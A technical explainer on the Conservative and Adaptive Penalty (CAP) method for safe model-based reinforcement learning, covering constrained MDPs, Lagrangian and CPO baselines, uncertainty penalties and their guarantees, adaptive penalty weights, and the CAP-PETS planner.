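# Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP): safe reinforcement learning with uncertainty added to predicted costs

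## Learning under a cost limit with an imperfect model

Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP) is a reinforcement learning method that trains an agent while keeping some measured harm, called the cost, under a limit. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward. Trial and error can damage a robot, so CAP's agent does much of it inside a learned model, which uses the agent's own data to estimate how actions change the state of the world. CAP adds a penalty to the predicted cost where the model is uncertain, and adjusts the weight of that penalty after each episode.

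Yecheng Jason Ma, Osbert Bastani and Dinesh Jayaraman of the University of Pennsylvania developed CAP with Andrew Shen of the University of Melbourne. They presented it at three workshops of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2021 and published the full paper at the AAAI conference in 2022. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) ask whether an agent can stay within a cost limit throughout training even though its model is wrong. They prove that it can, with high probability, for small problems with finitely many states and actions. For larger problems, they offer a heuristic version of CAP built on neural networks and count how often it breaks the limit.

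### The constrained problem

Researchers usually write such problems as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference. At time t the agent is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The environment returns a reward r and a cost c, then draws the next state from a transition distribution T, which depends only on the current state and action. The task is to find a policy π that solves

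maximize J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ C.

Here C is the cost limit, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. For a walking robot, the cost might be speed or torque that wears out its joints. A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, a feasible policy can still exceed it in single episodes.

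If an agent maximized reward minus cost, a large enough reward would outweigh any amount of harm. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for keeping reward and cost separate. They add that in safe learning, an agent may earn little reward while it learns, but its policy must satisfy the cost constraint in every training episode, including the early ones, when it knows least.

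With finitely many states and actions, and with T known, a CMDP is easy to solve. The trick is to stop searching over policies and search over occupancy distributions. A policy's occupancy distribution is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. Expected total reward is then the average of r under ρ, divided by 1 − γ, and the same goes for cost. Both are linear in ρ, so the CMDP turns into a linear program, a type of problem for which fast standard solvers exist:

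maximize over ρ ≥ 0:  (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to:  (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ C,

and for every state s:  Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The last line is the flow constraint. It requires the time spent in a state to equal the share that starts there plus the share that flows in from other states, and so rules out any ρ that no policy could produce. The transition distribution T appears nowhere else in the program, so this line is where a wrong model of the transitions does its damage.

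The solution gives the policy as the ratio π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), where the sum is over all actions a′ in state s. This policy can assign probability to several actions in a state, and in a constrained problem it sometimes must do so to be optimal. Csaba Szepesvári gives a two-state example in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), restated here with a cost. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right otherwise, and only the first step counts. On the left it can stay, for no reward, or cross to the right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. On the right it collects a reward of 1 at no cost. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.2. Always crossing has an expected cost of 0.8, which exceeds the limit. Never crossing satisfies the limit but earns an expected reward of only 0.2. Crossing from the left with probability 1/4 has an expected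 cost of exactly 0.2 and earns 0.4, twice as much as the best feasible policy that never randomizes.

Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M actions beyond those of a deterministic one. With a single cost limit, that policy randomizes between two actions in at most one state. Forbidding randomization also makes the problem harder to compute, since checking whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard, as Szepesvári shows. Ma and colleagues also write the policy as the action with the largest occupancy in each state, and call the two forms equivalent when the optimal policy is unique. In the example above, that rule would choose never to cross and would lose half the reward.

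### Two model-free approaches

When T is unknown, the agent cannot write down the flow constraint. Model-free methods do not need it and improve the policy from real experience alone. Two families of these methods form the background to CAP.

Lagrangian methods train the policy to maximize J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − C), where the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty on cost. After each round of experience, they update λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − C)), where α is a step size, so λ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The methods are simple and popular, and under suitable assumptions they converge to an optimal feasible policy.

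Lagrangian methods tend to break the cost limit before they converge. In the two-state example, the best response to a multiplier below 1 is always to cross, which violates the limit, and the best response to a multiplier above 1 is never to cross. At exactly 1 the agent is indifferent among all policies, feasible or not, so even the correct multiplier does not single out the right policy. A learner that responds fully to each multiplier will switch abruptly between always crossing and never crossing. Policies in deep reinforcement learning change more gradually, but the same tendency persists. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the multiplier responds late because it adds up past violations. It rises only after the cost exceeds the limit, and it stays high for a while after the cost has come down. In one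 of the paper's simulated robot tasks, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter cycle apart. Convergence proofs assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, and meeting that condition delays the response further. Extra terms in the update damp the oscillations, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation as a widely recognized problem for methods with a single multiplier.

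Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every intermediate policy close to feasible. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from the difficulty that an agent has data only from its current policy π, while the constraint concerns the next one, π′. They estimate the cost of π′ from the states that π visited, adding up how much more or less each of the new policy's actions would cost there than the old policy's usual behavior (the cost advantage). The estimate is good as long as π′ resembles π. CPO therefore maximizes estimated reward subject to two conditions: the estimated cost must be at most C, and π′ must lie in a trust region around π, meaning that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities, a measure of how far two distributions differ, is at most δ. The true cost of the new policy then satisfies

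J_c(π′) ≤ C + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state.

Smaller policy updates reduce the amount by which cost can exceed the limit under this bound, but the bound can still be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess term is about 1,400 times ε. If each time step costs at most 1, total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, yet an ε of only 0.1 puts the bound 140 above the limit, which is higher than any cost the policy could incur. Achiam and colleagues know of an update with a stricter guarantee, but they expect its steps to be too small for practical use. The algorithm they run also uses a linear approximation of the cost constraint and needs a recovery step when a policy is infeasible.

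In the original experiments, CPO drove cost almost directly to the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy updates overshot the limit in some tasks, most visibly when a simulated four-legged robot learned to run at around iteration 350 and its costs jumped before the penalty could adjust. Later comparisons are less favorable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The benchmark study *GUARD* (2023) found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, with CPO and related methods performing poorly as tasks grew more complex. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) observes that CPO's cost constraint has no effect on an update until the update reaches the limit. This may be one reason for the weaker results, since it leaves little margin for error in the approximations.

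Ma and colleagues group CPO with the Lagrangian policy-gradient methods and criticize them all for needing many samples and not guaranteeing that intermediate policies are safe. This is a little harsh on CPO, which does bound each update, though loosely. More fundamentally, the two methods guard against different errors. CPO uses real data but must extrapolate from the current policy to the next, so it keeps the two close. CAP can evaluate any policy in its learned model, however different from the current one, but the model may be wrong, so CAP adds a penalty to predicted costs where the model is uncertain. The CAP paper doesn't test which precaution works better in practice, because it doesn't include CPO as a baseline. It compares CAP with PPO (a standard method without constraints), the Lagrangian version of PPO, and FOCOPS (a more recent constrained method).

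CPO includes a small precursor to CAP's penalty. To leave a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues use a learned model to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state soon after each step, and add that probability to the step's cost. This raises the cost where the model predicts danger, whereas CAP's penalty raises it where the model lacks the data to predict well.

### Planning in a model that is wrong

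Real samples are dangerous as well as slow to collect, because any episode in the real environment could violate the cost limit. A model helps by letting the agent learn from simulated episodes, which harm nobody. CAP builds on a basic loop with three steps.

1. Fit a model of the transitions to all data collected so far, which at the start come from random actions.
2. Solve the constrained problem with the learned model in place of T.
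3. Run the resulting policy in the real environment, add what happens to the data, and return to the first step.

This loop does not ensure that a policy that is feasible in the model is also feasible in reality. Suppose a delivery robot can take a wet shortcut or a dry detour. The shortcut earns more reward, but each slip on it costs 1, and the cost limit is 0.1 per trip. The true chance of a slip is 0.15, but the robot has slipped only once in 20 trips on the shortcut, so its model estimates the chance at 0.05. Always taking the shortcut therefore meets the limit in the model, even though its true expected cost of 0.15 per trip exceeds it.

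This can easily happen by chance. With a true slip rate of 0.15, a robot will see one slip or none in 20 trips about 18% of the time. Optimization makes the problem worse, because a solver maximizing reward under a cost limit would tend to favor the routes whose danger the model understates. If the building had ten such shortcuts, each with its own 20 trials, the chance that at least one of them showed one slip or none would be about 85%.

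The loop does correct its low estimate, but the robot exceeds the real cost limit in the process. Another 100 trips by the shortcut bring about 15 slips, where the limit allows 10, and raise the estimate to 16 in 120, or 0.133. The solver now takes the shortcut on three trips in four, which gives a cost of 0.1 in the model but still about 0.11 in reality. If bad luck had instead produced six slips in the first 20 trips, the estimate would have been 0.3, and the robot would have used the shortcut on only a third of its trips. Its real cost would have been 0.05, within the limit, though it would have lost some reward. An overestimate therefore does much less harm than an underestimate, which is the argument for erring on the side of high predicted costs, provided that the error shrinks as data come in.

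### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Whether more data can shrink the penalty added to predicted costs depends on the kind of uncertainty the penalty measures. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, and more data do not reduce it. Even if a robot's slip rate is known to be 0.15, no one can predict whether it will slip on the next trip. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, such as having too few trips to estimate the slip rate accurately. The standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.08 after 20 trips and about 0.008 after 2,000.

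A cost penalty should track epistemic uncertainty. The model's expected cost already includes the chance of a slip, so penalizing that randomness again would make the robot forever avoid a noisy route that is within the cost limit. Wendl and colleagues, who also add an uncertainty penalty to predicted costs, define the two separately. The environment has random noise of fixed variance, and epistemic uncertainty is the set of models that remain plausible given the data, which narrows from episode to episode.

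In a gridworld, the agent can measure its uncertainty from lack of data by counting how often it has tried each action in each state. Neural networks don't provide such a count, and the usual substitutes separate this uncertainty from noise less cleanly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the variance across an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict a distribution over next states, mixes epistemic uncertainty (from lack of data) with aleatoric uncertainty (from noise), and that researchers have interpreted penalties of this type as measuring either or both. To the extent that such a penalty reflects noise, it keeps penalizing the agent in places the agent already knows well.

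## The uncertainty penalty and its safety guarantee

CAP's penalty has to be at least as large as the amount by which the learned model can underestimate a policy's cost. Ma and colleagues bound that amount, prove that a penalty equal to the bound keeps policies within the cost limit, and give a formula for the bound in problems with finitely many states and actions. The formula produces penalties far too large to use, even in the paper's small gridworld.

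### From a wrong model to a wrong cost

T̂ is the learned model's transition distribution, Ĵ_c(π) is the cost the model predicts for policy π, and ρ̂ is the occupancy distribution of π in the model. V(s) is the expected discounted cost π incurs from state s onward in the real environment.

The derivation swaps the model for the real environment one transition at a time. Imagine an episode whose first j transitions follow the model and whose later transitions follow the real environment, and call its expected cost W_j. Then W₀ is the real cost J_c(π), and W_j approaches Ĵ_c(π) as j grows. W_j and W_{j+1} differ in a single transition, the one out of the state at time j. After it, both episodes continue in the real environment, where the expected remaining cost is V. Hence

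W_j − W_{j+1} = γ^{j+1} E[ E_{s′∼T} V(s′) − E_{s′∼T̂} V(s′) ],

where the outer expectation runs over the state and action that π reaches at time j in the model. Summed over all j, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π) = (γ/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ̂(s, a) [ E_{s′∼T(s,a)} V(s′) − E_{s′∼T̂(s,a)} V(s′) ].

The error in the predicted cost is a weighted sum, over the states π visits in the model, of the model's error in predicting the cost that follows the next transition. Predicting the wrong next state adds nothing to this sum if the predicted and true states are equally harmless.

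The identity comes from work on reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, proved a "telescoping lemma" with the roles reversed, taking the value function from the learned model and the weights from the real environment. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used the version above for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. The MOPO version suits planning better because a planner can compute ρ̂ from the model and can often bound V without knowing it.

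Both terms must use the same V, because the next step of the proof compares the expectations of one function under two distributions. The proof in the CAP appendix mistakenly has the real environment's value function in the first term and the model's in the second, along with a stray factor of 1/(1 − γ) on the left. The lemma itself is correct as stated.

### Why the penalty transfers feasibility

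Nobody can evaluate the identity directly, since T and V are unknown. Two substitutions turn it into something an agent can compute.

The first replaces V by its largest possible size, β. If each step costs between 0 and c_max, then V lies between 0 and β = c_max/(1 − γ). The expectations of such a function under two distributions differ by at most β times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. The second substitution replaces this distance, which is also unknown, by the uncertainty estimate u(s, a), on the assumption that u is at least as large as the distance for every state and action. This gives

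J_c(π) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ̂(s, a) [ c(s, a) + γβ u(s, a) ].

The right-hand side is the cost of π in the learned model when the cost of each step is c + γβu instead of c. If this penalized cost is at most C, the policy's real cost is also at most C. CAP therefore solves the linear program from the previous section with T̂ in place of T and c + γβu in place of c.

In the delivery-robot example, the model predicted a 0.05 chance of a slip when the true chance was 0.15. The two distributions over "slip" and "no slip" are 0.10 apart, and a slip has a cost of 1, so any u of at least 0.10 raises the predicted cost to 0.15 or more. The shortcut then no longer looks safe enough to take every time.

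The bound holds for all policies at once because the condition on u involves only states and actions. The solver tends to pick policies whose danger the model underestimates, so a guarantee for a single policy fixed in advance would not be enough.

Ma and colleagues state the lemma for more general distances, each defined by a class of test functions. For the finite case, they follow Yu and colleagues in taking all functions with values between −1 and 1 and equating the resulting distance with total variation, when it is twice the total variation distance. The mistake is harmless if costs are never negative, because V then spans a range of β rather than 2β, but if costs can have either sign, the penalty would have to double. In the CAP proof, they also call the condition on u "equivalent" to safety, when it is only sufficient. Errors at different states can offset each other, so a smaller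 penalty may be safe even if no one can prove it.

### The guarantee for finite problems

It remains to find a u that is large enough. With finitely many states and actions, the agent can estimate T by counting how often each next state followed each state-action pair. Let n(s, a) be the number of visits to a pair, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the tolerated probability of failure. Theorem 4.3 of the CAP paper sets

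u(s, a) = √( (|S| / (8 n(s, a))) · ln(4|S||A| / δ) )

and concludes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that is feasible in the penalized program is feasible in the real environment.

This covers a single round of planning. An agent that plans anew in each of K episodes has K chances to fail, so Corollary 4.4 allows each episode a failure probability of only δ/K. By the union bound, the probability that at least one episode fails is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities, which is δ. The formula becomes

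u(s, a) = √( (|S| / (8 n(s, a))) · ln(4K|S||A| / δ) ),

and all K policies are then feasible with probability at least 1 − δ. The price is small, because K appears only inside the logarithm.

The guarantee, like the cost limit, applies to expected cost and not to single episodes. It also sets no lower bound on reward. Yu and colleagues prove that MOPO's policy earns nearly as much reward as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, but the CAP paper has no similar result. Its optimization problem maximizes the reward that the model predicts, without correcting that prediction.

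### Counts that depend on earlier policies

The proof of the corollary has a gap because it uses a concentration inequality that applies to a number of samples fixed in advance, whereas n(s, a) depends on what the agent has seen. For example, an agent may stop visiting a pair after a few bad outcomes, and the samples it has at that point are not typical for a sample of that size. Splitting δ over K episodes does not solve this, because the count is still random within each episode.

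The standard remedy is to make the bound hold for every visit count that could occur. Suppose we drew a long list of next states for each state-action pair in advance, and each visit revealed the next entry. The agent's policies determine how many entries it sees, but not what they are. If the bound holds for the first entry, the first two, and so on, it holds wherever the agent stops.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) give comparable guarantees and cover every possible count more easily. Both keep a separate count for each time step of an episode, so a count rises by at most one per episode and never exceeds K, the number of episodes. The K inside their logarithms is therefore enough. In CAP's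 gridworld, each round collects 500 samples, so a count can climb much higher than the number of rounds.

The gap is easy to close for problems of that size. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance after n draws exceeds ε with probability at most 2^|S| · exp(−2nε²). For 64 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.1 and every count up to 15,000, u = 5.6/√n is enough. The corollary's formula gives about 10/√n, so it is large enough, although its proof does not show this. In very small problems, the formula can be too small even with fixed counts. With two states, two actions, δ = 0.01 and every transition equally likely to lead to either state, the chance that some state-action pair's error exceeds the u of Theorem 4.3 is about 2.6% after many visits, when it should be at most 1%. A corrected constant would fix this.

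### A guarantee that needs somewhere to start

Under the corollary, any policy the penalized program returns is safe, but the program may not return one. Before the first visit to a pair, n is zero and u is infinite, so the program has a solution only if some policy can avoid every unvisited pair. The guarantee also doesn't cover CAP's initial random actions.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the agent is given a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost c⁰ is below the limit C. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, runs that policy until its penalized cost in the model falls below (C + c⁰)/2, the midpoint between its real cost and the limit. From then on the penalized program has at least one solution, and the algorithm can search for better ones. It also adds a bonus to the reward of rarely visited pairs to keep the agent exploring. With high probability, OptPess-LP never violates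 the limit, and its total shortfall in reward grows only in proportion to √K, up to logarithmic factors. If the agent is given only the cost of a strictly safe policy and not the policy itself, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant independent of K.

The 2024 DOPE+ paper calls the safe policy a necessary assumption, because an agent with no information cannot meet the constraint at first. CAP's theory can omit this assumption only because its guarantee is conditional on the program having a solution. When there is no solution, the corollary is still true but provides no safety guarantee.

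The guarantee also requires a known β and a known cost function, but these conditions are easier to meet. β follows from the largest possible cost per step. The cost function must be known because u covers only errors in the transitions. Liu and colleagues estimate costs from noisy observations and add a term for the error in those estimates.

### The penalty in an 8 × 8 gridworld

The CAP paper's gridworld has 64 states and 4 actions, and a 20% chance at every move that the agent slips in a random direction. Training lasts K = 30 rounds of 500 samples each, and γ is 0.99. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so β = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With δ = 0.1, the corollary's formula gives

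u = √( (64/(8n)) · ln(4 · 30 · 64 · 4 / 0.1) ) ≈ 10.05/√n,

and the penalty added to each step's cost is γβu, or about 995/√n.

| Visits to a pair (n) | u | Penalty per step (γβu) |
|---|---|---|
| 59 (all 15,000 samples, spread evenly) | 1.3 | 130 |
| 15,000 (all samples on one pair) | 0.08 | 8.1 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.1 |

At the end of training, with the samples spread evenly, u is still about 1.3. The total variation distance between two distributions is at most 1, so the formula still gives no information about the model's error. The penalty is 130, while the real cost is at most 1 per step.

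The cost limit in the experiment is 0.1, apparently as an average per step. Even if a single pair had received every sample in the experiment, its penalty would be 81 times the limit. The penalized program therefore has no solution at any point in training. A larger δ would not help, since even δ = 1, which guarantees nothing, lowers the 10.05 only to 9.1. To bring the penalty below 0.1 everywhere, the agent would need to visit each pair about 100 million times, which would take about 25 billion samples. If the limit of 0.1 applied to the total discounted cost, the agent would need 10,000 times as many samples.

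Most of the excess comes from β, because the bound allows for a single wrong transition leading from a state with no future cost to one with the maximum cost at every step forever. In a small grid where the agent slips often, the future cost probably varies much less from state to state. The number of visits needed grows with the square of β, so if V were known to vary by at most 5, about 250,000 visits per pair would be enough, which is still far more than in the experiment.

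Other proven penalties are no smaller than CAP's. The penalty of OptPess-LP would be about 30,000/√n in this gridworld, some 30 times CAP's, if a horizon of 100 steps replaced the discount factor. DOPE+ reduces the penalty's dependence on the horizon H. Its predecessor, DOPE, allows for any value function to be as large as H. DOPE+ instead bounds how much the values can vary over a whole episode, which reduces the main coefficient of the penalty from 2H to 8√H. This improves the theoretical rate, but the new penalty has extra terms that shrink only over very long training. With H = 100 and 30 episodes, one of these terms alone adds about 935 to the cost of each step, regardless of the visit count.

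Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may leave the program without a solution. In practice they replace its constants with an adjustable weight κ, setting u = κ/√n. The penalty still falls with more visits at the rate statistics suggests, but the proof no longer applies. CAP's zero violations in the gridworld therefore support the heuristic but do not test Corollary 4.4. It is unclear from the paper whether κ also includes the factor γβ, so its values of κ are not directly comparable with the 10.05 above.

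### Guarantees beyond finite problems

Visit counts don't help a robot with continuous joint angles, because it never returns to exactly the same state. Two methods from 2026 have safety proofs for continuous state spaces, which rely on stronger assumptions about the environment.

Wendl and colleagues call theirs SOOPER. Its penalized cost has the same form as CAP's, c(s, a) + λ‖σₙ(s, a)‖, where σₙ is the model's epistemic uncertainty about the next state in episode n. The weight is

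λ = C̄ · (γ/(1 − γ)) · (1 + √d) · b/σ,

where d is the number of state dimensions, σ the standard deviation of the environment's noise, and b the factor by which σₙ must be multiplied to cover the model's true error. C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel, the function that describes how smooth the dynamics are. If the maximum cost is the larger of the two, the first two factors together are exactly CAP's γβ. The rest converts an error in the predicted next state into a difference between distributions. Dividing by σ makes the penalty larger in quieter environments, because two narrow bell curves with slightly different centers overlap less than two wide ones. With γ = 0.99, C̄ = 1 and 17 state dimensions, λ is about 507 · b/σ, so this weight is not small either.

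SOOPER can tolerate a large penalty because it applies the penalty to a different policy than CAP does. The agent starts with a safe but mediocre prior policy. Before each action, it adds the cost incurred so far to the penalized cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the prior policy. An excessive penalty makes the agent switch too early and lose reward, but it always has a safe option, whereas CAP's optimization problem may have no solution.

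The proof assumes Gaussian noise, dynamics whose smoothness has a known bound, and a calibrated model, meaning one whose stated error range contains the truth everywhere with high probability. It also assumes that the prior policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and that its expected cost from any state under the true dynamics is no higher than that of the best feasible policy. This last condition is demanding. Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove safety in every episode with high probability and bound the total reward lost during learning. They report that SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than competing methods in two sets of simulated tasks, and also worked on real hardware.

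*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier SOOPER paper, argues that tightening of this kind is too conservative. Its method, SBSRL, draws several complete models from those that the agent considers plausible, and accepts a policy only if the policy meets a slightly tightened limit in every one. This avoids a weakness of penalties, which add enough cost to cover the worst possible error at every step at once. Each sampled model describes one way the environment could behave, so errors can offset each other and the predicted cost can never exceed what a real episode could cost.

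For the guarantee, at least one sample must be close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues show that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples M satisfies

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where B bounds how far the true dynamics depart from the prior model, and φ(ζ) grows as the required closeness ζ gets stricter. M rises exponentially with the number of dimensions d. If B²/2 + φ(ζ) equals 2 and δ is 0.1, one dimension takes 16 samples and 17 dimensions take more than 10¹⁵. Vignola and colleagues concede that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice, so here too the numbers in the proof are not the ones that anyone uses.

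Vignola and colleagues' other assumptions resemble SOOPER's: Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics, and at least one policy that is safe by a margin under every initially plausible model. They also require that the information gained grow slowly as data accumulates. Under these conditions, SBSRL stays within the limit in every episode with high probability and finds a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes. The proof covers models built from Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an error range with each prediction. For high-dimensional robot tasks, the researchers replace the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks and report safe learning in simulation and on a real robot.

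## Adjusting the penalty and planning with neural models

After each episode, the agent compares the cost of its policy π with the limit and updates the penalty weight κ:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c(π) − C)),

where α is a step size. A cost above the limit raises κ, so the next policy must stay further from states where the model is uncertain. A cost below the limit lowers it. Ma and colleagues adjust κ during training because a value that suits one environment or stage of training can be too weak or too strong for another.

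In the gridworld, CAP sets the initial κ by starting at 10 and halving it until the penalized linear program has a solution. The agent therefore starts with nearly the largest penalty that still leaves it a policy. That penalty may still be too small, and Ma and colleagues say that CAP's first policy is not guaranteed to meet the cost limit.

In larger environments the agent cannot compute J_c exactly, so it uses the cost of the one episode it has just run. A safe policy can have a high-cost episode by chance, which raises κ unnecessarily. Over many episodes such errors mostly cancel, except when κ is close to zero, because the max stops κ from falling below zero but does not limit upward steps.

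### Integral control

Ma and colleagues call the update a PI (proportional-integral) controller. In control engineering, a PI controller responds both to the current error and to the sum of past errors. Leaving aside the max, CAP's rule gives

κₜ = κ₀ + α Σ (J_c(πᵢ) − C), summed over all episodes i before t,

which contains only the sum of past errors. This is integral control without the proportional term. The ordinary Lagrange multiplier update has the same form, and Stooke and colleagues trace its oscillations to this.

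Their remedy, the PID Lagrangian method, computes the multiplier from three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, J_c − J_c,prev)).

Here Δ is the current excess J_c − C, I is the running sum of past and present excesses (never allowed below zero), and J_c,prev is the previous cost. The proportional term responds immediately to an excess and disappears when the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term responds to rising cost even while the policy is within the limit. In simulated robot tasks, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations, and the derivative term removed overshoot in one of the harder tasks. A larger K_I alone also suppressed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The CAP paper does not test the proportional or derivative term.

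Rearranging the integral control update shows that the average cost over K episodes is at most C + (κ_K − κ₀)/(αK), where κ_K is the weight after the last episode. If κ stays bounded, the average excess over the limit shrinks to zero as training continues. Individual episodes can still violate the limit, and many may.

### What κ puts a price on

κ weights the uncertainty u inside the cost constraint, unlike a Lagrange multiplier, which weights cost against reward. κ has no effect where u is zero, so if the model were perfect and u were zero everywhere, CAP would solve the true constrained problem at any κ. A Lagrangian method would still need to find the right multiplier.

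Suppose an agent must choose one of two routes in each episode, with a cost limit of 0.1 and α = 10.

| Route | Reward | Predicted cost | u | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | higher | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| B | lower | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.085 |

At κ = 1, the penalized cost is 0.13 for A and 0.095 for B, so the agent takes B. The true cost of B is 0.015 below the limit, so κ falls by 0.15 per episode. After four episodes it reaches 0.4, where A's penalized cost is exactly 0.1. The agent now takes A, which has the higher reward, and violates the limit. The violation raises κ by 0.2, to 0.6, and the agent returns to B.

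If the model does not change, the pattern repeats every seven episodes, with three trips by A and four by B. The average cost is exactly 0.1, but three of every seven episodes violate the limit. A fixed κ of 1 would have avoided every violation. The adaptive rule cannot stay at 1, because B's cost is below the limit and every safe episode lowers κ. Adding a proportional term would not help much. It could change the order of the trips, but the integral term would still bring the average cost to 0.1 as long as the running sum stays above zero.

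Only new data can end the cycle. Each trip on route A improves the model, and once A's predicted cost exceeds 0.1, no value of κ makes the route acceptable. The agent then stays on B, and κ falls to zero within a few episodes. If a third, poorly explored route became available at that point, the agent would add no penalty to that route's predicted cost.

The rule therefore moves cost toward the limit whether cost is above or below it, and it can shrink the penalty below what the theorem requires. In the example, κ must be at least 0.8 to cover the model's error on A, but it never rises above 0.6 during the cycle. In the gridworld, Ma and colleagues observe that κ oscillates and drifts downward, and they take this as a sign that CAP uses feedback well. They may be right, but κ would follow a similar path if the agent were repeatedly trying smaller penalties until its cost exceeded the limit.

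The rule also fails when the model is wrong but u is zero. If u were zero on route A, A would look safe at every κ. Each trip would raise κ by 0.2 and make the agent more cautious everywhere else, without making A less attractive.

### CAP-PETS

For problems with continuous states and actions, where the linear program no longer works, Ma and colleagues build CAP on PETS, a planning method from 2018 that uses an ensemble of probabilistic neural networks. CAP-PETS has five networks. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states, with a mean and a standard deviation for every state dimension. The uncertainty estimate is

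u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖_F,

where Σᵢ holds the standard deviations that network i predicts. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. With 17 state dimensions and a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 in each, u would be about 0.41. A separate network learns the cost function, which the theorem assumes is known, and the planner adds κu to its prediction.

CAP-PETS has no policy network. It chooses actions with the constrained cross-entropy method, which Wen and Topcu developed for safe reinforcement learning:

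1. Sample 500 plans, each a sequence of 30 actions, from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Simulate each plan in the learned model and add up its reward and its penalized cost.
3. If at least 50 plans are within the cost limit, keep the 50 of these with the highest reward. Otherwise, keep the 50 plans with the lowest penalized cost, whatever their reward.
4. Refit the Gaussian to the 50 plans kept (the elites) and return to step 1.

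After five rounds, the planner outputs the mean of the last Gaussian. The agent carries out only the first action and then plans again from the state it reaches, as is usual in this kind of planning. Each real action therefore takes 2,500 simulated plans.

Even with a perfect model, this planner could exceed the limit. When too few plans are feasible, it still returns a plan, which may be over the limit. It also never checks the mean plan it outputs. If half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean may run into it. The planner also ignores anything after the 30th step.

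The neural versions also update κ differently, using Adam, a standard optimizer that divides a running average of recent gradients by their typical size. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first episode moves κ by about 0.1 whether the cost is 1 or 50 above the limit, whereas the printed rule with α = 0.1 would move it by 0.1 or by 5. Adam keeps κ from jumping wildly, but the guarantee about average cost no longer follows. The running average can also keep κ moving in the old direction after the cost has crossed the limit. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, describes the same choice for Lagrange multipliers, "for a smooth update".

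Ma and colleagues start κ at 1.0 with a learning rate of 0.1 for tasks with numerical states, and at 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.01 for tasks with images, so the adaptive rule still needs some tuning by hand. Lagrangian methods have a similar problem. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the effectiveness of these methods depends crucially on the multiplier. According to OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*, a large starting value or learning rate of the multiplier can reduce the agent's reward, and small ones can lead to violations.

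### An episode's limit and a short plan

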